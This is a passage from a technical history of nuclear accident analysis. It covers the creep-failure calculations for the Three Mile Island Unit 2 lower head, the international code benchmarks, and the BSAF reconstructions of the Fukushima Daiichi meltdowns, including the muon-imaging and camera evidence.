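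There was some reason to worry about the tubes, because when workers later pushed wires up 17 of them, all but one were blocked by melt or collapsed parts. Rempe, Stickler and colleagues (1994), in *Margin-to-Failure Calculations for the TMI-2 Vessel*, compared two models of how far melt runs down a tube before it freezes. One typically gave distances several orders of magnitude longer than those measured in the recovered nozzles. The other, which assumes that turbulence carries heat out of the whole stream, fitted the measurements. For the shortest nozzle stub, 1.3 centimetres high, this second model predicted that melted fuel would freeze before it got below the vessel.

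Melt made mostly of metal could have run further, but instrument readings suggested that the metal had solidified on reaching the lower head. The tubes outside the vessel should therefore have been no hotter than the cooling water. At 15 megapascals, the highest pressure after the melt arrived, their margin to failure was about 96 per cent. Creep would have taken at least 10¹⁵ hours to break them.

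For tube ejection, the analysts assumed that the hot spot was at its peak temperature when the pressure reached 15 megapascals, since nobody knew whether the two had coincided. The stress in the weld was then 12.3 megapascals, against a strength of 30.8, which gives a margin of 60 per cent. Even if both peaks had continued, creep would have taken about 7 hours to break the weld, or 4 hours on the least favourable inputs, and the peak temperature lasted only about half an hour. The analysts had no strength data for the weld metal at such temperatures, so they used data for the tube alloy, which probably understated the weld's strength. They also ignored part of the weld. The case against both kinds of tube failure is strong, which left the steel of the lower head as the remaining place where the vessel might have failed.

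### The heat from the debris

At 0.13 watts per gram, the 19 tonnes of melt gave off about 2.47 megawatts when they arrived. The measurement could be wrong by about 20 per cent either way, so the true value was probably between 2 and 3 megawatts. The lower head contained about 35 tonnes of steel, judging by its dimensions. If all the decay heat had gone into that steel and stayed there, the temperature would have risen by about 6 °C a minute, going from 327 °C to 727 °C in little more than an hour.

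The melt also carried heat from the core. If it arrived at about 2,630 °C and had a specific heat of roughly 500 joules per kilogram per degree, cooling it to 727 °C would release about 18 gigajoules, as much as decay heat would produce in two hours. Solidifying it would release more.

In principle, water could have removed the decay heat quite easily. At about 10 megapascals, the pressure in the vessel when the melt arrived, boiling 2 kilograms of water a second absorbs more than 2.47 megawatts. But it was difficult to get the water to the heat, because a crust forms on top of a molten pool and slows the escape of heat upwards, while the underside of the debris rests on the steel.

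### The load on the steel

The main load on the lower head was the pressure inside it. The debris weighed less than a thousandth as much as the force that the pressure exerted on the bottom of the vessel. The stress from pressure in a thin spherical shell is easy to work out. Pressure p pushes down on a circle of area πR², and a ring of steel with an area of about 2πRt has to hold it back, where R is the radius of the shell and t its thickness. Dividing the force by the area of steel gives

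σ = pR / 2t

The wall was about 13.7 centimetres thick, and the radius to the middle of the wall was 2.28 metres. At 15 megapascals the stress was therefore

σ = 15 × 2.28 / (2 × 0.137) ≈ 125 megapascals

At 10 megapascals it was about 83. The next table compares the higher figure with the strength of the vessel's steel measured in the project's tests.

| Temperature of the steel (°C) | Tensile strength (megapascals) | Strength compared with a stress of 125 megapascals |
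|---|---|---|
| 600 | 239–257 | About double |
| 700 | 110–146 | About equal |
| 800 | 77–79 | Less than two-thirds |
| 900 | 40–49 | Little more than a third |
| 1,000 | 30 | About a quarter |
| 1,100 | 20 | About a sixth |

If the whole lower head had been at 800 °C, it would have torn immediately at full pressure. The hot spot was hotter than that through at least a third of the wall, so it could not have carried its share of the load. It survived because the cooler steel around and behind it carried that load instead. Whether the vessel would fail therefore depended on the temperature of the rest of the lower head, which the microscope work had narrowed only to between 327 and 727 °C.

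### The predicted failure

To fill this gap, the analysts calculated how the lower head heated up from the moment the melt fell. They first simulated the melt falling through the water and found that less than 1 per cent of it broke away and solidified on the way down. They therefore assumed that it landed as a liquid.

Rempe and colleagues also checked whether the falling stream could have made the hot spot. The stream could have heated the steel enough where it struck, but only for a few minutes at most, and the steel had been near its peak temperature for about 30 minutes. The hot spot must have formed later, under debris already lying on the lower head. They suggest that this debris either produced more heat or touched the steel more closely than debris elsewhere, but they had no evidence to choose between these explanations.

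In the nominal case, which used best estimates for the inputs, the calculated temperature of the lower head's inner surface rose above 900 °C. This contradicts the steel samples, which show that the metal outside the hot spot stayed below 727 °C. Only a run with every important input at the low end of its range came close to agreeing with the samples, but it did not reproduce the rapid cooling of the hot spot.

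The analysts then calculated whether a vessel heated in this way would hold. Their simpler model divided the wall into 20 layers. At each step it took the pressure from the plant's records, worked out the stress and temperature in every layer, and looked up how long steel would last under those conditions. The time to rupture, t_r, came from a standard formula, the Larson–Miller parameter:

P = T × (11 + log₁₀ t_r)

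T is the absolute temperature in degrees Rankine, and t_r is in hours. The formula assumes that P depends only on the stress, so tests at one temperature can be used to predict the time to rupture at another. With the project's data, the formula predicts that steel under a stress of 125 megapascals will rupture after about ten hours at 600 °C and little more than half an hour at 700 °C. The formula seems too pessimistic at the lower temperature, because a Belgian specimen at 600 °C lasted 23 hours under a higher stress of 155 megapascals.

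If steel would last ten hours under certain conditions, one hour uses up a tenth of its life. The model added up these fractions for each layer:

D = Σ (Δt / t_r)

When D reached 1, the layer counted as broken and the others had to carry its load. The vessel counted as failed once the surviving layers were too weak to carry the load. A second, two-dimensional model also allowed stress to shift from hot steel to cooler steel along the curve of the lower head.

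| Model and heating | Predicted failure, in hours after the melt arrived |
|---|---|
| Simple model, nominal heating | 1.7 |
| Simple model, low heating | 2.3 |
| Two-dimensional model, low heating | 1.9 |
| Two-dimensional model, low heating plus the hot spot | 1.5 |
| Two-dimensional model, hot spot on a lower head that stays near 327 °C elsewhere | No failure |

The pressure history explains much of the timing. About 1.6 hours after the melt arrived, a valve behind the stuck relief valve was closed, which stopped steam from escaping, and the pressure began to rise. It reached about 14.5 megapascals half an hour later. In the simple model with low heating, the vessel still had a margin of about 45 per cent at two hours and none at 2.3 hours. Statistical uncertainty in the creep data changed the simple model's results by only about ten minutes.

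The real vessel then spent nearly three hours at about 14.4 megapascals without failing. Stickler and colleagues used this fact to estimate how hot the wall had been, by holding the simple model at that pressure and trying different wall temperatures. With the inner surface at 727 °C, the vessel failed within an hour. At 627 °C it lasted between 1 and 30 hours, depending on the temperature of the outer surface, and at 527 °C between 40 and 250 hours. Most of the lower head had therefore probably cooled to around 600 °C or less by the time the pressure was high. This is a narrower range than the microscope work could give, but it relies on the same creep model that had wrongly predicted failure.

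### Water in cracks and gaps

The debris samples had suggested slow cooling, but calculations that assumed slow cooling predicted that the vessel would fail. The hot spot had cooled quickly, though the steel does not show when. The conclusion that the lower head cooled within about two hours of the melt's arrival comes from the calculations, which predict that the vessel would otherwise have failed when the pressure rose.

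A separate calculation, which does not rely on any model of the steel, also provides good evidence that the debris cooled substantially. The analysts added up the energy that entered and left the vessel between the arrival of the melt and the rise in pressure, using the decay heat and estimates of the flow through the pumps and the relief valve. In every case they tried, including those with the least favourable inputs, the debris had lost enough energy to solidify all of the material on the lower head and cool it by between 420 and 2,250 °C. This range is so wide that it gives little indication of how cold the debris became.

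Their explanation was that water had reached the debris in two ways. Some seeped into cracks and slowly cooled the material around them, while the interior of the larger pieces stayed hot. Some also ran through a narrow gap between the debris and the steel and quickly cooled the vessel. Water could have gone down the gap and come back up through the cracks as steam. According to the calculations, cracks making up less than 1 per cent of the debris's volume would have been enough to save the vessel, and a gap of 1 millimetre could explain how fast the hot spot cooled.

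These calculated numbers show that the explanation is physically possible, but they rest on an assumed 1-millimetre gap. The crews' video showed cracks in the surface of the debris and gaps between the debris and the nozzles, but nobody measured a gap along the vessel wall during the accident. The hammer that broke up the hard layer would also have destroyed much of the evidence. Slow cooling in the debris samples does not rule out fast cooling elsewhere, because the laboratories had examined less than 7 of the 19,000 kilograms, as Rempe and colleagues point out.

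The melt destroyed the original temperature sensors, but their wires fused into new junctions inside the debris that could still register temperature. Readings from these junctions indicated that parts of the debris stayed above 727 °C for three days. This is consistent with cooling through cracks and a gap, which would have chilled the outside of the debris first. It also means that a cool vessel wall does not prove that the debris as a whole was cool.

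### Why there was no final margin

The calculations could also have been wrong about how the steel fails. The eight specialists in structural mechanics who reviewed the work had agreed on the damage sum as the test for creep. When the results came in, they noticed that steel with a damage sum of 1 had often stretched by less than 10 per cent. They proposed a different test, in which the vessel failed only when its stretching ran out of control.

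The reviewers knew that the vessel had survived, so a new test that made survival more likely deserves some suspicion. But they had a good reason for it, because in the project's own tensile tests at 700 °C and above, specimens usually stretched by 40 per cent or more before they broke.

The analysts ran both tests with the hot spot in place and less and less heat going into the rest of the lower head. The percentages in the next table are shares of the heat in the nominal case.

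| Test for failure | Slow cooling only | Hot spot also cools rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| Damage sum reaches 1 | Survives at 25%, fails at 33% | Survives at 50%, fails at 75% |
| Stretching runs out of control | Survives at 50%, probably fails at 62.5% | Survives at 62.5%, fails at 75% |

With slow cooling, the vessel could survive about twice as much heat under the second test as under the first. But under either test it failed at 75 per cent of the nominal heat, so a better test could not by itself explain why the real vessel held, and some additional cooling was still necessary.

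The project therefore could not give a best estimate of the margin to failure, which was its purpose. Stickler and colleagues say that the methods for predicting vessel failure were too uncertain to assess the margin accurately. The project did produce one figure for a special case, a hot spot on an otherwise cool lower head. If the worst combination of temperature and pressure after the pressure rose had continued, that vessel would have lasted about another eight hours. This is not an estimate for the real vessel, because the steel outside the hot spot may have been hundreds of degrees hotter than this case assumes.

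The work still showed that tube failure was very unlikely in this accident, and that the temperature of the whole lower head mattered more than that of the hot spot. It also revealed a form of cooling that the accident codes of the time left out. The analysts found this omission only because they could compare their calculations with the vessel's steel. They would have concluded that the vessel must have failed if they had relied on the debris data and the codes alone.

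### Later experiments

The failed prediction led to further tests of how hot vessels break. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Sandia Lower Head Failure Project*, it implied that the modelling of lower-head failure was not yet mature. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico had done eight tests for the NRC with realistic vessel material and geometry. Eight countries then funded a $1.9 million joint project, which ran from September 1998 to June 2002 and tested the effects of lower pressures, sudden pressure changes and a large temperature difference across the vessel wall.

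These experiments gave modellers measurements of when a heated lower head tears and how large the opening is. They addressed the uncertainty about how the steel fails, but not about whether water had got underneath the debris at Three Mile Island.

Two NEA joint projects, RASPLAV and MASCA, studied the melt by melting mixtures of reactor materials at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. In MASCA, molten steel could take up uranium from the fuel, become denser than the rest of the molten pool and sink. That would change which part of the vessel gets hottest. The hard debris at Three Mile Island had no separate metal layer, so the vessel there is a poor guide to accidents in which one forms.

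Researchers in Japan and South Korea tested the gap more directly by pouring molten aluminium oxide into steel vessels that contained water. Narrow gaps formed, and water entered them and cooled the steel. This makes the explanation for Three Mile Island more credible, although aluminium oxide is only a substitute for melted fuel and produces no decay heat. Steam rising through a gap also restricts the flow of water down it, which limits the cooling, and the heat from a deeper pool of melted fuel could exceed that limit. The developers of the simulation code MAAP have added a model of gap cooling.

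Better computer codes still cannot calculate how close the Three Mile Island vessel came to failing, because the calculation depends on how hot most of the lower head became and when it cooled. Neither the instrument readings nor the steel provides this information.

### Lessons for operators

The project's two main lessons for operators dealing with a damaged core were to keep water flowing into the reactor and to limit the pressure in the vessel.

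The first follows fairly directly from the accident. Water covered the core again at about 200 minutes, so the lower head was full of water when the melt fell into it 24 minutes later. Every version of the cooling explanation requires that water, and Stickler and colleagues call its presence instrumental. But there was no comparison vessel with the same debris and no water, and a single success cannot show how much water is enough or that water would save a vessel with twice as much melt in it. At Fukushima, where the reactors went without water for hours, melted fuel escaped from the vessels.

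The creep tests support the second lesson better than the accident does, because in the accident the pressure rose to about 15 megapascals and the vessel held. At 700 °C, a specimen under 95 megapascals broke after 1.3 hours, while one under 42 megapascals lasted 46 hours. In the Three Mile Island vessel, pressures of about 11 and 5 megapascals would produce these stresses. Cutting the pressure by a little more than half would therefore make steel at that temperature last about 35 times as long.

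Operators may find it hard to follow both lessons at once. Opening a relief valve lowers the pressure, but it also lets water escape as steam, which is how the Three Mile Island core dried out. Lower pressure helps with cooling only if pumps can add more water than the valve lets out. The fire engines at Fukushima Unit 2 could not do this once they had run out of fuel.

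## The first computer reconstruction of the Fukushima meltdowns, 2012–2015

While laboratories were still studying the steel from Three Mile Island, the NEA's safety committee was using the accident as a benchmark for severe accident codes. More than twenty years later, the first Fukushima project applied the same method to three reactors at once.

### Testing the codes on Three Mile Island

*Thermal-hydraulic analysis of the Three Mile Island Unit 2 reactor accident* (Hashimoto and Soda, 1991) describes how a task group of the committee set the accident as a standard problem for computer codes. Hashimoto and Soda ran the Japanese code THALES, while a French team used CATHARE and a German team used ATHLET. The US Department of Energy and the NEA jointly organised the work. *Summary of the Three Mile Island Unit 2 Analysis Exercise* (Golden, Akagane and colleagues, 1989) reports that the results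 were similar in kind but "quantitatively quite different".

The final report followed in 1991, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Progress Made in the Last Fifteen Years through Analyses of the TMI-2* (2005) lists that report's conclusions for four phases of the accident. The first phase lasted 100 minutes, until the operators had turned off the main pumps. Every team reasonably estimated the pressure and remaining water at the end of this phase, a calculation that requires only a balance of mass and energy.

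In the second phase, up to 174 minutes, the core dried out and began to melt. The codes performed adequately until the pressure started to rise, then diverged on pressure and hydrogen. In several simulations, the pressuriser drained after the operators shut off the leaking relief line. Its water cooled the simulated core, but the real core kept melting.

At 174 minutes the operators restarted a pump, and water reached the hot core and produced a large amount of hydrogen. None of the codes reproduced this, and none could model the last phase, up to 300 minutes, when crusts formed around the melt and some of the melt ran down to the lower head.

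Some of the inputs were also uncertain. The plant's records included the times of the main events, but nobody had recorded how much water entered the cooling circuit through the make-up line or left it through the let-down line. The six organisations, from five countries, that contributed to the 2005 review had each estimated these flows independently, adjusting them until the simulated pressure matched the recorded pressure. By then the codes were much better at calculating hydrogen, but according to the review, none could reproduce the vessel's survival unless the analyst tuned the model to do so.

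If a simulation with adjusted inputs disagrees with another, either the inputs or the codes could be responsible. To help separate the two, a working group of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) had teams simulate an invented accident at a plant similar to Three Mile Island. The NEA's *Ability of Current Advanced Codes to Predict Core Degradation, Melt Progression* (2009) describes this exercise, the agency's first benchmark of severe accident codes in almost 20 years. The boundary conditions were prescribed, so the differences between results came mainly from the codes and how the teams set them up. The exercise could not show which code was right, because an invented accident has no real outcome to compare with the results. A follow-up covered later stages of melting and the operators' countermeasures, though the NEA's *Ability of Current Advanced Codes to Predict In-Vessel Core Melt Progression*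 (2015) acknowledges that the codes are less reliable there.

### The Fukushima teams and their data

BSAF phase 1 returned to real accidents, for which data were missing. The NEA's summary report counts sixteen participating organisations from eight countries but lists seventeen. They formed thirteen teams, twelve of which ran computer codes. The thirteenth, from the French atomic energy commission (CEA), did an analytical study of Unit 1. The Institute of Applied Energy (IAE), a Japanese research body, co-ordinated the comparison and also took part with its own code, SAMPSON.

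The project aimed to work out how the accident had unfolded and what state the reactors were now in, to improve the codes, and to give Japan information for dismantling the plant. Its budget was 160,000 euros, according to the NEA.

The simulations ran from the earthquake to about noon on 17 March 2011, by which time water injection was cooling the reactors steadily. They covered events from the first loss of water to the erosion of concrete under the vessel, but the teams left the hydrogen explosions and the release of fission products for a later phase.

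TEPCO worked with Toshiba, Hitachi-GE Nuclear Energy and two fuel makers, Global Nuclear Fuel-Japan and Nuclear Fuel Industries, to compile the plant's specifications in a common database. The database also contained a timeline of operations and the surviving measurements. TEPCO estimated the decay heat of each unit.

Much of the plant data was proprietary, and Japan needed diplomatic agreements with the other countries before the companies could share it. The Russian team worked without this data and adapted data from a Russian type of reactor. The agreements and the boundary conditions both delayed the calculations. The teams did not settle the boundary conditions until October 2013, eleven months after the project began. The delays left the teams only about half a year for their best simulations.

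The database also had gaps. For example, it did not specify whether the concrete under the reactors contained steel bars, which affects how much gas the concrete gives off when melt erodes it. Each team had to make its own assumption, although this was a detail of the plant's construction, not of the accident, and could presumably have been looked up.

### The common case

The teams did two rounds of calculations. In the first, called the common case, every team used the same boundary conditions to expose the differences between the codes. These conditions came from simplified estimates of the mass and energy flowing in and out of each reactor.

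The reconstruction worked only partly, because the agreed inputs were doubtful. Some created physically impossible conditions that made codes stop, and others gave results that contradicted the measurements.

The calculated water levels for **Unit 1** differed notably, though it should have been the easiest reactor to reconstruct because almost no equipment ran after the tsunami. This was mainly because the teams assumed different amounts of water in the reactor at shutdown. The reactor received no fresh water for about 13 hours, so any error in the starting amount went uncorrected.

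**Unit 2** was harder to simulate because its steam-driven pump, the RCIC, ran uncontrolled for a long time. The German calculation failed. In simulations by a French and a Japanese team, the reactor stayed at high pressure while its relief valves opened and closed, which did not match the instrument readings. The agreed inputs also included a fairly large flow of water from the fire engines, which prevented serious core damage in most of the simulations. The vessel failed only in the IAE's simulation.

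At Unit 3, the codes agreed on the pressure while the RCIC was running. Once the larger HPCI pump took over, the codes generally calculated too high a pressure, and several stopped running.

The common case was still useful as a starting point, and it showed which inputs mattered most. But the teams could not use it to rank the codes, because a code that missed the measured pressure might have modeled the physics poorly or might have calculated correctly from a wrong figure for the water.

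### The best estimate case

In the second round, each team could change the boundary conditions to fit the measurements. The match improved greatly, and some of the changes made good physical sense. For Unit 2, the teams assumed that the RCIC had filled the reactor with water up to the steam pipes. Water then entered the turbine with the steam and slowed it, so the pump delivered less water, and the system regulated itself. With this assumption, all the calculations gave plausible water levels and pressures for the first 70 hours.

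A second puzzle at Unit 2 was that the containment pressure had risen very slowly, even though the RCIC had been sending steam and hot water into the suppression chamber for three days. Something must have been removing heat or letting steam out. The teams assumed that seawater from the tsunami had flooded the room around the suppression chamber and cooled it. Seven of them calculated that this would have required more than 2,000 tonnes of water, enough to cover about a quarter of the chamber. JAEA instead removed as much heat in its model as it needed to match the pressure.

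The seven teams' agreement on 2,000 tonnes is weak evidence for that figure, because they started from similar decay heat and fitted the same pressure record. They were therefore bound to find roughly the same amount of missing heat, and so of water. There was no direct evidence of how much water had entered the room, and the teams disagreed about when it had come in. They had also discussed a leak from the containment as another explanation.

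Each team could submit only one best estimate, the scenario its analysts found most plausible. A team that could have matched the measurements equally well with the vessel intact or broken had to choose one. The spread between the teams' estimates is therefore not a proper measure of uncertainty.

### How a good match can mislead

The water that fire engines pumped at Unit 3 illustrates the problem with fitting. The total pumped is known, but not how much reached the reactor. Some teams assumed that half did, and others less than a tenth.

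A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how much the share of water reaching the core matters. Unit 3 produced about 2,380 megawatts of heat at full power. By the usual approximation for decay heat, it was still producing about 9.5 megawatts when the fire engines started, nearly 43 hours after shutdown. Heating and boiling a kilogram of cold water takes about 2.6 megajoules, so this heat could boil away about 13 tonnes an hour. Suppose the engines pumped 40 tonnes an hour. If half of that reached the core, the core would get 20 tonnes an hour, more than enough to replace what boiled off. If only a tenth reached it, the core would get 4 tonnes an hour and continue to dry out.

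Now suppose that the instruments show a steady water level and that two teams try to reproduce it. For the level to stay the same, the water coming in must equal the water boiling off:

f × W = (Q + R) / h

Here W is the flow from the fire engines, f the share of it that reaches the core, Q the decay heat, R the heat from zirconium reacting with steam, and h the heat needed to warm and boil each kilogram of water.

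| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Decay heat, Q (megawatts) | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Heat from zirconium, R (megawatts) | 0 | 5 |
| Water boiled off (tonnes an hour) | 13 | 20 |
| Share of water that must reach the core, f | 33% | 50% |
| Match with the measured water level | Exact | Exact |
| Hydrogen produced (kilograms an hour) | 0 | About 120 |

Both shares are within the range the real teams used. At least one of the two codes must be badly wrong about the zirconium, but the water level cannot show which, because each team chose f to make up for its own value of R. The level would test the codes only if the teams knew f independently. They could also compare their results with data they had not used for fitting, such as a hydrogen measurement.

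The BSAF teams generally chose the flow of water into the reactor to match the water level they expected in the core. The NEA notes that this choice strongly affected how much hydrogen formed in their simulations and whether the vessel failed.

The containment pressure at Unit 3 also did not settle whether the vessel had failed. Teams whose simulated vessel held could reproduce the measured pressure, up to the explosion, by assuming a reasonable size for the opening through which the operators vented gas. In the simulations where the vessel failed, the melt eroded the concrete and produced much more gas, so the teams added a leak in the containment to let it out. The vessel failed in two of the three simulations that matched the pressure best overall, those by the Electric Power Research Institute and Sandia National Laboratories, and held in the third, by Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute.

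### Agreement until the core lost its shape

The codes agreed fairly well on the early part of each accident, when the fuel rods were still standing. The best-estimate calculation gave the following amounts and times, in hours after the earthquake.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water falls to the top of the fuel | 2.7–3.3 (one team: 1.6) | 73.5–76.4 | 34.3–38.7 |
| First fuel rod melts | 4.0–5.3 | 77.3–80.7 | 38.4–43.6 |
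| Hydrogen from the core (kilograms) | 350–1,000 | 300–1,300 | 400–2,000 |
| Share of the core that melted or was damaged, if the vessel held | – | 20–70% | 40–60% |
| Debris in the containment, if the vessel failed (share of the core) | 45–110% | – | 60–100% |

The figure of 110 per cent includes steel from the bottom of the vessel. For Unit 2, the teams whose simulations showed the vessel failing calculated that 70 to 100 per cent of the core had been damaged.

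In each unit, the codes calculated similar amounts of hydrogen at first, while the fuel rods were intact and the area of hot zirconium exposed to steam was easy to calculate. Once the core collapsed, that area depended on how each code modelled the debris, and the estimates diverged. Breaking a lump into pieces a tenth as wide gives it ten times the surface area, which could make the reaction much faster. The final amounts of hydrogen differed by a factor of about three in Unit 1, four in Unit 2 and five in Unit 3.

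Uncertain inputs can explain only part of the disagreement about hydrogen. The spread for Unit 2 was comparable to that in the NEA's exercise on a hypothetical accident at Three Mile Island, in which the teams used the same boundary conditions. Much of the disagreement would therefore probably have remained even with better data on the fire engines.

The teams also differed on where the containment leaked. They had divided their simulated cores into different numbers of cells, and could not determine how much this affected their results.

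### Which vessels failed

The next table gives the outcome for the vessel in each team's best estimate. A dash means the team did not simulate that unit.

| Team | Code | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIEMAT and the nuclear regulator, Spain | MELCOR | Failed | Held | Held |
| Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute | MELCOR | Failed | Held | – |
| Nuclear Regulation Authority, Japan | MELCOR | Failed | – | – |
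| Sandia, the NRC and the Department of Energy, United States | MELCOR | Failed | – | Failed |
| Paul Scherrer Institute, Switzerland | MELCOR | – | – | Held |
| Electric Power Research Institute, United States | MAAP | Failed | Held | Failed |
| CRIEPI, Japan | MAAP | – | Held | – |
| IAE, Japan | SAMPSON | Failed | Held | Failed |
| IBRAE and Rosatom, Russia | SOCRAT | Failed | Failed | Held |
| IRSN, France | ASTEC | Failed | Failed | Failed |
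| JAEA, Japan | THALES 2 | – | Failed | Failed |
| GRS, Germany | ATHLET-CD and COCOSYS | – | Not reported | Failed |

Only **Unit 1** produced a clear result. In all eight simulations, the core melted, the vessel failed and melt began to erode the concrete below. This is stronger evidence than the matches at the other two units because the core was already breaking up before anyone tried to inject water, so modelers did not have to guess how much water reached it. The result assumes that the isolation condensers provided no useful cooling after the tsunami. If one of them did cool the reactor that evening, the simulated events occur too early in all eight cases.

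Muon imaging, which uses particles from space to show dense material much as an X-ray shows bone, also gave some independent support for a total meltdown in Unit 1. The first tentative images showed nothing identifiable where the core had been, though this does not show how far down the fuel went.

The details were much less certain. In the IAE's simulation, the vessel failed after about 6 hours, and in the others after 10 to 18. The Spanish team calculated about five times as much gas from the concrete as three of the other teams did, perhaps because of the missing information about the steel bars. At the end of the six days, the melt had not reached the containment's steel liner in any of the simulations, but it was still eroding the concrete in all except the IAE's.

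At **Unit 2**, the vessel held in five simulations and failed in three. It now held in the IAE's simulation, which had been the only one where it failed in the common case. The majority is weak evidence for an intact vessel, since the outcome depended heavily on the assumptions about water. Another reason for doubt was that water injected into the reactor was reaching the pedestal, so there might be at least a small hole in the bottom of the vessel.

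**Unit 3** was the most uncertain. It had the most measurements, but nobody knew how much water the HPCI had delivered in its last hours. The teams' estimates of when the core began to melt varied by about five hours, and they disagreed on whether melting began before or after reactor pressure dropped at about 09:00 on 13 March. The vessel failed in six simulations and held in three. Teams using MELCOR got both results, so the choice of code alone did not determine the outcome.

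The project also could not check its results against the reactors. One of its stated objectives was to validate the codes with data from the dismantling work, but hardly any such data existed yet. Inspection results and fallout measurements became available only in the second phase.

### Advice for removing the fuel

The third aim was to help the people who would dismantle the reactors. The codes calculate the average composition of the debris, which for Unit 1 was about half uranium dioxide, with 10 to 30 per cent stainless steel in almost all of the results. They do not calculate the debris's hardness or internal structure, so the report's practical advice came mostly from chemistry and from the differences between these reactors and Three Mile Island.

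The Fukushima reactors contained more zirconium relative to their fuel than the Three Mile Island reactor did, and some of it may have stayed metallic. Cutting the debris could expose small lumps of this metal, which might catch fire in air and spread radioactive dust. The control rods contained boron carbide, which dissolves in molten steel and forms extremely hard compounds as the steel solidifies. Gas escaping from the cooling metal could also have left holes more than a centimetre wide, in which a cutting tool would catch. Decommissioning engineers could use these warnings to design their tools, but they still did not know whether the fuel of Units 2 and 3 was inside the reactor vessels or underneath them.

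## The second reconstruction, tested against inspections and fallout, 2015–2018

During the second phase of the benchmark, BSAF-2, cameras filmed what looked like melted fuel under the reactor vessels of Units 2 and 3, so the teams could check their simulations against evidence from inside the reactors.

Phase 2 extended the simulations from six days to 500 hours, or about three weeks. The teams also modelled the movement of fission products from the fuel into the environment, so they had to add the reactor buildings to their models. Canada, China and Finland joined the eight countries of phase 1, although the NEA's summary report on phase 2 (2021) lists no Chinese organisation among the fourteen partners that did the analyses. The budget rose to 270,000 euros. According to the NEA, the project held several workshops where participants discussed their calculations with other experts and compared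 them with measurements and inspection results.

### Forward and forensic calculations

The NEA distinguishes two ways of using a severe accident code. In the forward approach, analysts let the code predict how the accident develops. In the forensic approach, they force the code or its boundary conditions to reproduce events known from the plant's records. One calculation can combine the two, so it matters which results the analysts forced.

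At Unit 2, the containment pressure fell sharply about 89 hours after the earthquake. Every team assumed that a permanent leak had opened at about that time, usually at the bolted flange of the containment's steel head. The simulations reproduced the pressure drop only because the analysts had added this leak.

The pressure before the leak is a better test. It had risen to nearly 0.8 megapascals, and teams whose codes calculated more than 800 kilograms of hydrogen generally came closer to matching it. But the teams did not examine whether something else, such as steam leaking directly from the vessel into the containment, could have raised the pressure as much.

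Unit 1 had far fewer measurements. Operators read the reactor's pressure only twice between 5 and 12 hours after shutdown, and at some point in that period it dropped without anyone lowering it. The Korean and Sandia teams assumed that heat had ruptured a main steam pipe, at 5 and 6.1 hours. The other teams assumed smaller leaks, for example at an instrument tube, a relief valve or a pump. All of these explanations are broadly consistent with the two readings, so it is not possible to tell from them which is right.

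A code that reproduces a known event only when an analyst forces it may contain a poor model. But the NEA points out that some of the mismatch may be due to chance, since the exact moment when part of a melting core collapses varies randomly.

### The predictions

The next table summarises the teams' results. Times are in hours after shutdown.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of calculations | 9 | 9 | 8 |
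| Vessel fails | 7.5–17.2 | 83–129 in seven, 441 in one, never in one | 43–73 in seven, 102 in one |
| Debris in the pedestal (tonnes) | 111–196 in eight, 282 in one | About 16–160 in most | 21–244 |
| Concrete still eroding at 500 hours | Almost all | Four | Most |

The figure of 282 tonnes for Unit 1 comes from France's IRSN, which assumed that everything in the core and the whole lower head had ended up in the pedestal. The French atomic energy commission is not in the table because it calculated only the erosion of the concrete in Unit 1, not when the vessel failed.

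These ranges are wider than those in the executive summary of the NEA's report, which gives about 7 to 15 hours for Unit 1 and 43 to 73 hours for Unit 3. The summary leaves out the IRSN's 17.2 hours for Unit 1 and the 102 hours that Japan's CRIEPI calculated for Unit 3, so the teams appear to agree more closely than they did.

### Muon imaging

The first evidence about where the fuel had gone came from muon imaging. Muons form when cosmic rays hit the atmosphere, and a detector next to a reactor counts how many arrive from each direction. Fewer arrive from directions with more matter in the way.

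Fujii, Hara and colleagues (2019), in *Investigation of Unit-1 Nuclear Reactor of the Fukushima Daiichi*, describe how they turned these counts into tonnes. For each angle, they compared the number of muons counted beside the reactor, N, with the number counted where nothing stood in the way, N₀:

N / N₀ = (muons with momentum above p₀) / (muons with momentum above 1 GeV/c)

Physicists know roughly how many muons arrive with each momentum, so they can calculate p₀, the lowest momentum a muon needs to get through. A muon with more momentum can cross more matter, so p₀ gives the amount of matter along the path. The method cannot distinguish fuel from steel.

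At Unit 1, the team used two detectors made of plastic bars that flash when a muon hits them. Radiation outside the building reached 0.5 millisieverts an hour, so each detector sat in a box with iron walls 10 centimetres thick, and the whole assembly weighed 20 tonnes. After 90 days of measurement, the team estimated that about 22 tonnes of material remained where the core had been, compared with about 160 tonnes of fuel assemblies before the accident.

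TEPCO reported on the other two reactors in *Locating Fuel Debris inside the Unit 2 Reactor* (2016) and *Locating Fuel Debris inside the Unit 3 Reactor* (2017). The detectors at these reactors were smaller and could be placed with the bottom of the vessel in view. All figures in the table are in tonnes.

| | Unit 1 (2015) | Unit 2 (2016) | Unit 3 (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the core had been | 22 | 20–50 | 30 |
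| Bottom of the vessel | Not measured | 160 | 90 |
| Bottom of the vessel before the accident | – | 35 | 35 |
| Above the core, measured | 32 | 70–100 | 120 |
| Above the core, from the design | 72 | 80 | 80 |

The last two rows are a useful check because the steel structures above the core had probably changed less than anything below them. The measurement was about 40 tonnes too low at Unit 1 and 40 tonnes too high at Unit 3. An error of this size does not affect the main finding, that most of the fuel had left all three cores, or cast much doubt on the large mass found at the bottom of the Unit 2 vessel. At Unit 3, however, the bottom had gained only 55 tonnes, not much more than the error, and TEPCO concluded only that some debris might remain there.

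Public accounts sometimes overstated these results. TEPCO's press release on Unit 2, *Muon Examination of Unit 2 Fuel Debris Status Analyzed* (2016), counts the 70 to 100 tonnes above the core as fuel debris, although the company's technical document attributes about 80 tonnes there to ordinary steel structures. The NEA's report on phase 2 states that muon imaging showed very little debris in the lower head of Unit 1. But TEPCO says nobody measured that area, and Fujii and colleagues explain that too few muons reached their detectors at the necessary angle. They saw no sign of dense material there, but muons arriving at such shallow angles may have enough energy to pass through debris.

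### Debris on camera

In July 2017 TEPCO sent a remotely operated submersible into the flooded pedestal of Unit 3, as it describes in *Unit 3 Primary Containment Vessel Internal Investigation* (2017). Its cameras filmed lumps near the pedestal wall that appeared to have melted and solidified, according to the BBC's *Fukushima disaster*. The NEA puts the height of the debris at up to 2.5 metres.

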